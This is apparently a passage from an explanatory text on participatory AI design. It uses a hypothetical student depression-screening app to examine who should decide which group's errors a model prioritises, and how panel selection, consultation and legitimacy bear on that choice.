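Other evidence suggests that information about results can change people's minds. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviews 39 studies. In one, people generally opposed using race and gender in a program for pretrial decisions, but became much more supportive after learning that doing so could improve outcomes for minorities. By contrast, Lima and colleagues found no effect when they told participants about past discrimination in hiring or bail. A team that wants informed answers about a priority should therefore explain who would gain and who would lose from it, as well as why a group might deserve it.

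Self-interest can affect judgments too. Two studies in the review found that people tended to consider an algorithm fairer when it gave them a good result. The review also found very little research outside Western democracies, and 23 of the 39 studies took place in the United States. A team in another country can't assume its users would answer the same way.

### Choosing the people who choose

If users are to decide which group comes first, the team must choose which users to ask. Suppose it plans a panel of 12 for the screening app. Students in group B would get two or three seats in proportion to their numbers, but the team might give them six if it thinks they have more at stake. Either choice assumes something about whose interests count, which is what the panel was supposed to decide. The team could ask another panel to allocate the seats, but it would have to choose that panel too.

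The philosopher Robert Goodin examined the same circular problem for whole societies in "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives" (2007). Voters can't decide who has a vote until somebody has decided who the voters are. Goodin thought the best principle was to include everyone whose interests a decision affects. But who is affected depends on what people decide and which options they consider. He concluded that the principle must cover everyone any possible decision might affect, which could be nearly everybody.

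For the screening app, this would include many people besides its 1,000 users. Counsellors would have to deal with false alarms, and students already waiting for an appointment might have to wait longer. The chosen model would also affect future students. If the university could spend the money on another counsellor instead, every student who might need counselling would have an interest in the decision.

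This principle helps designers identify whose interests to consider, but it is a poor way to decide whom to invite to the discussion. Equal votes would also let thousands of people with little at stake outvote a few with much at stake. In "Democracy and Proportionality" (2010), Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed giving people power in proportion to their stakes. That is fairer, but someone must estimate the stakes before the discussion starts.

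### The most affected first

Young (2025), in *Participatory AI?*, recommends starting with the people a system is most likely to harm because of their identity, job or economic position. The design justice movement likewise builds the process around people whom designers usually overlook. Young expects these people to suggest specific changes that will also protect others, but does not claim that they represent everyone.

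Young contrasts this with two common alternatives. Companies that consult only users overlook other people the product affects, such as students kept waiting by a false alarm. Projects that consult a random sample of the public may let people with little at stake outweigh those with the most to lose.

The students with the most to lose from the screening app are probably those whose depression it would miss. The team can't invite them because it doesn't know who they are. The best substitutes may be students who have recovered from depression, especially if nobody noticed it for a long time. They know how much harm a missed case can do. But they may know less about the harm of a false alarm, which affects other students, so the team should also invite people whom a screening tool has wrongly flagged.

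This approach is still partly circular, because the team has to judge who is most affected. But the team can improve that judgment with evidence. It might begin by asking former patients whom it has overlooked, then invite those people next. If they say that students who work at night are the hardest for the app to read, the team can check this against its data.

### Drawing names at random

Citizens' assemblies choose members by lot so that organisers can't pick people who already agree with them. A large enough random sample will also roughly match the population. Young gives the example of forums run by Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, with thousands of participants around the world. One question was whether users should have romantic relationships with AI chatbots.

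A small panel may include no one from a small group. If the team draws 12 names from the app's 1,000 users, there is about a 7% chance that none will come from B's 200 members. For a group of 100, such as the students who work at night, the chance is about 28%. The team can prevent this by reserving seats for particular groups, which is called *stratified* selection, but it must then decide which groups deserve them.

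People can also decline the invitation. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 users are severely depressed. If 5% of them accept and 20% of the other users do, the volunteers will include 5 severely depressed people and 180 others. The severely depressed group would fall from 10% of users to less than 3% of volunteers. A panel drawn from the volunteers could have the right mix of ages and genders and still include nobody with severe depression.

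People with direct experience can best explain how an error harms someone, while a random sample is a better guide to what users in general would accept. The screening team could ask former patients and wrongly flagged students to describe the harms, then ask a random panel to weigh those harms. The panel would have concrete cases to discuss, and the people with the most at stake would not have to persuade the team on their own.

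### People who can't or won't take part

The people organisers fail to reach are often the worst off. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, mention people who struggle to read, have little spare time or don't belong to the right networks. An evening workshop about the screening app would exclude students who work at night. Payment, different meeting times and a way to answer privately would help some of those left out take part.

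Others need someone to speak for them. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023), one researcher on a public-sector project said the children it affected had no say because they could not legally make decisions. Some projects used substitutes, including other people and computer models of participants' preferences. For the screening app, a counsellor could speak for students who are too ill to attend. But counsellors mostly meet students who have sought help, so they may know little about those who never do.

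Refusal can also be an answer. Birhane and colleagues describe a project in which Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and labelled 300 hours of their language in ten days. They then kept the recordings from companies, because they wanted Māori people to build any technology that used them and to benefit most from it. If gay students refuse to tell the screening team their sexual orientation, the team shouldn't treat this simply as missing data, because the students may think the risk of a leak outweighs any gain in accuracy. The team could offer them the app without that question and record that it can't measure the app's error rate for gay students.

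### Unpaid work and empty consultation

Participating takes time, and others may get most of the benefit. Sloane, Moss and colleagues point out in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) that people already do a lot of work for machine learning, often without pay or consent. For example, web users label photographs when they complete a test to prove they are human. Students who fill in depression questionnaires so that a company can improve its app are working for that company too.

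Sloane and colleagues want companies to ask for consent, offer a way to opt out and pay people who take part. Some researchers already compensate participants. Cheng and colleagues paid each participant $30 for about 90 minutes, while Tong and colleagues entered people who finished their survey in a raffle for gift cards. Payment makes it easier for people with little money to attend, but it does not give them any say over the result.

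Sloane and colleagues also warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses participation to make a project look fair. They cite urban planning, where experts may hold the workshops a city requires for a building permit but ignore the residents. Their paper relies on examples like this and does not measure how common the problem is.

Delgado and colleagues analysed 80 research projects that used participatory methods to design AI systems, and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners who had worked on such projects.

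| What happened | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Participants helped shape the user interface | 80 |
| Project leaders chose the participants | 74 |
| The same participants took part more than once | 18 |
| Participants could influence the model itself, such as its inputs or goal | 8 |
| Participants helped shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Participants could reject AI as a solution | 0 |

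The choice of which users to put first depends mostly on the model, so about nine in ten of these projects gave participants no way to influence it. A student who helps word an alert has not had a say in whether the app misses more people in A or B.

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because Delgado and colleagues searched for papers that described the design of AI systems. If participants had persuaded a team to hire a counsellor instead of building an AI system, the project might never have produced such a paper.

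### When others profit from participation

A powerful organisation can also take over what participants have made, or use their presence to justify its own plans. Birhane and colleagues call this *co-optation*. In their example, British administrators in 1920s Africa ruled through local chiefs, which made colonial rule look participatory while leaving power with the British.

Birhane and colleagues' modern example is Masakhane, a community of more than 400 people working on machine translation for African languages. Members collected the data, built and tested models, and voted on meeting agendas. They produced 46 benchmarks for translation from English into 39 African languages and from three other languages into English. Birhane and colleagues warn that, because members share their work, companies could use it in products that earn money without helping the languages' speakers, but they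 do not document a case of this.

The same could happen with the screening app. Students in B might volunteer extra data to make the app work better for them, and the company might then use that data to sell a product to insurers. A written agreement could limit what the company may do with the data, but students would need some way to enforce it.

### Is a little participation better than none?

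Several of the people Delgado and colleagues interviewed defended limited consultation. One said that "participatory" often meant two hours in practice, but thought that was better than nothing. Researchers have deadlines and budgets, and participants have other demands on their time. At the food charity described earlier, nobody could have voted on where to send every donation.

This defence is convincing if the two hours change something. A student could point out in ten minutes that night workers' sleep looks irregular even when they are well, and the engineers could then fix the problem. But a short meeting can be worse than none if the team uses it to silence later complaints. Birhane and colleagues quote Sherry Arnstein, who warned in 1969 that, in American city planning, participation without a shift in power lets those in charge claim they considered every side.

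A team can make this less likely by announcing beforehand which decisions are open. It might say, "You can choose between Models 1 and 2, and you can stop the launch, but you can't change the budget." Afterwards, the team can include the panel's requests in the record of its decision, along with the team's reasons for refusing any of them.

Delgado and colleagues don't think participants must control every project. When a team is choosing the colour of a button, it may reasonably ask them only for advice. The case for sharing power is much stronger when a decision will give some users more wrong results so that others get fewer.

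The benefits of participation are also hard to measure. Birhane and colleagues argue that some, such as new skills and a sense of power, develop slowly and don't show up in a cost-benefit analysis. That is a fair point about benefits to participants, but a team that claims participation made the model better for B should still check error rates.

### Systems built for everyone

Participation is harder when a system has no particular users or purpose, as with foundation models, which are large models that other developers adapt to many uses. In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024) argue that there is a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how much communities can shape a model meant to work almost anywhere.

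They give two reasons. The first is that a few companies control most of these models and have little incentive to share decisions with the public. The second is that people know most about their own circumstances, while the developers want rules that apply everywhere. A teacher can say a lot about how an AI tutor might fail pupils in her classroom, but she would find it much harder to say whether a model should value respect more than clarity in general.

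Suresh and colleagues propose adding a layer between the general model and each local use. In healthcare, for example, patient groups could pool recordings of different accents and dialects and use them to improve a shared program for transcribing appointments. They could also list the errors that worry them most and test for those. Each clinic would then decide with its patients and staff whether to use the program.

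This would let small groups share the work instead of starting again at every clinic. It would also let people who know how the errors affect patients set the priorities. But the patient groups would still have to decide whose dialect to improve first, and they would depend on a company that could change the underlying model. The paper's examples are hypothetical, so they don't show that such groups would get the money or cooperation they need.

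Young, who also worked on that paper, accepts that local participation conflicts with the way companies and governments run large systems, but argues that communities can make the technology more useful by directing developers to real problems. *Participatory AI* (2025) likewise argues that participatory design must adapt to AI, and proposes a framework based on about two years of work.

### What AI companies have asked the public

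For its project Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic recruited about 1,000 American adults to vote on rules for a chat assistant and suggest their own. According to Suresh and colleagues, Anthropic kept the rules with wide support and used them in training. It left out more divisive ones, such as rules about whether the model should put the good of the individual or of the group first.

So the public did influence how a model was trained. But designers who look for agreement will tend to discard the question of who should come first, because people disagree about it. If the screening team kept only the principles that nearly everyone in A and B supported, it might end up with "be accurate" and "respect privacy", neither of which would help it choose between Models 1 and 2.

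OpenAI has funded several projects on public input through its Democratic Inputs to AI grant programme. Suresh and colleagues found that many projects of this kind gave no clear guidance on how to use the results.

In 2025, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes the behaviour it wants. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that people largely agreed with the document and that the company made changes based on the disagreements. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is investing in this kind of public feedback.

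A change to the document is a real result, but users won't notice any difference until the models follow it. Wide agreement can also hide a problem for a small group. If 90% of 1,000 people approve of a rule, the other 100 could include all 50 members of a group that the rule harms. A company that wants to find such cases should compare groups' answers.

In these exercises, the companies or the researchers they funded chose the people and the questions, and the companies decided which answers to adopt. Suresh and colleagues therefore rate such projects mostly as consultation. A company could give the public more power by agreeing in advance to publish every proposal that wins a majority and to explain why it rejects any of them.

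### Does a fair procedure make the outcome right?

Their answer sometimes settles the matter. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that if people freely make fair bets and nobody cheats, the winnings are fair however they turn out, because there is no other standard by which to judge them. In a criminal trial, however, the right verdict depends on whether the defendant committed the crime, so a court can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person.

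Choosing a model is somewhat like a trial, in that the procedure can't change the facts. However people vote, Model 3 makes more errors than Model 2 in both groups, and missed cases can do harm. But careful, well-informed people could disagree about whether to accept 32 more errors in A to prevent 20 in B. A fair procedure can help most with that disagreement, because the team has to decide without proof that either side is wrong.

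Defenders of democracy often say that a fair procedure makes a decision *legitimate*, meaning that the people who made it had the right to do so and that those who lose have a reason to accept it even if they think it was a mistake. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Jeremy Waldron argued that people who disagree about justice still have to act together, and that a vote shows them equal respect by counting each person's view equally. One person surveyed by Webb and colleagues similarly cared more about an open and equal process than about which algorithm the university used.

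On this view, a student in A could think Model 1 was better but accept Model 2 because the panel had heard students like her and could have decided the other way. She could also keep arguing for Model 1 at the next review.

The opposing view is that some outcomes are wrong no matter who agreed to them. In the survey about health insurance described earlier, the second most popular choice was to train the model only on data from white people. If that option had come first, it would still have served everyone else badly. A participant in Cheng and colleagues' study wanted high-risk predictions to match existing data on which groups suffer abuse. The researchers warn that this could reinforce past injustice, for example if neighbours and officials have reported some families more readily than others.

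Thomas Christiano offers a way to combine the two views in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008). He argues that democratic decisions have authority because they treat people publicly as equals. They lose that authority when a majority uses them to deny some people equal standing. A panel could therefore have the right to choose between Models 1 and 2, even the worse one, but not to decide that students in B don't matter.

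A panel chosen by a company also has less authority than a democratic government. Birhane and colleagues point out that citizens have a right to hold their government to account, and argue that exercises run by private organisations can't replace democratic politics. Twelve invited students can't consent for the other 988 users. The lack of consent matters less if students are free to delete the app. If the university requires everyone to use it, the decision should go through a body that students elect or can challenge.

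### What participants should not be able to decide

A panel should not have the power to break the law or give away other people's rights. For example, it shouldn't be able to vote to reveal which students the app has flagged, even if most students would find this useful, because only the flagged students can consent to sharing their own health data.

The team also shouldn't choose a model that is worse for one group and better for nobody unless someone can name another benefit. Some people in the cancer study seemed to prefer such a model. People may have a reason that the error rates don't capture. For example, they might accept a less accurate model because the more accurate one requires data on each student's sexual orientation. The team should ask for the reason before it rejects the choice.

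Finally, the panel should not be able to leave a group with a system that does it more harm than good. If the system would harm one group more than it helps, the only acceptable choices are to switch it off for that group or improve it before they use it.

Whoever sets these limits could get them wrong or choose them to protect the company. The team should therefore publish the limits and the reasons for them before the panel meets, and let participants appeal to someone outside the team, such as a university ethics committee. The committee could correct a limit based on bad evidence.

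Limits can also leave participants with nothing to decide. Under the 25% limit described earlier, Model 2 is the only sensible choice, so a vote on the three models would be a formality. The team should tell the panel that the limit has settled the choice, let it challenge the limit, and ask it about a question that is still open, such as how to reduce the 40 errors that Model 2 would still make in B.
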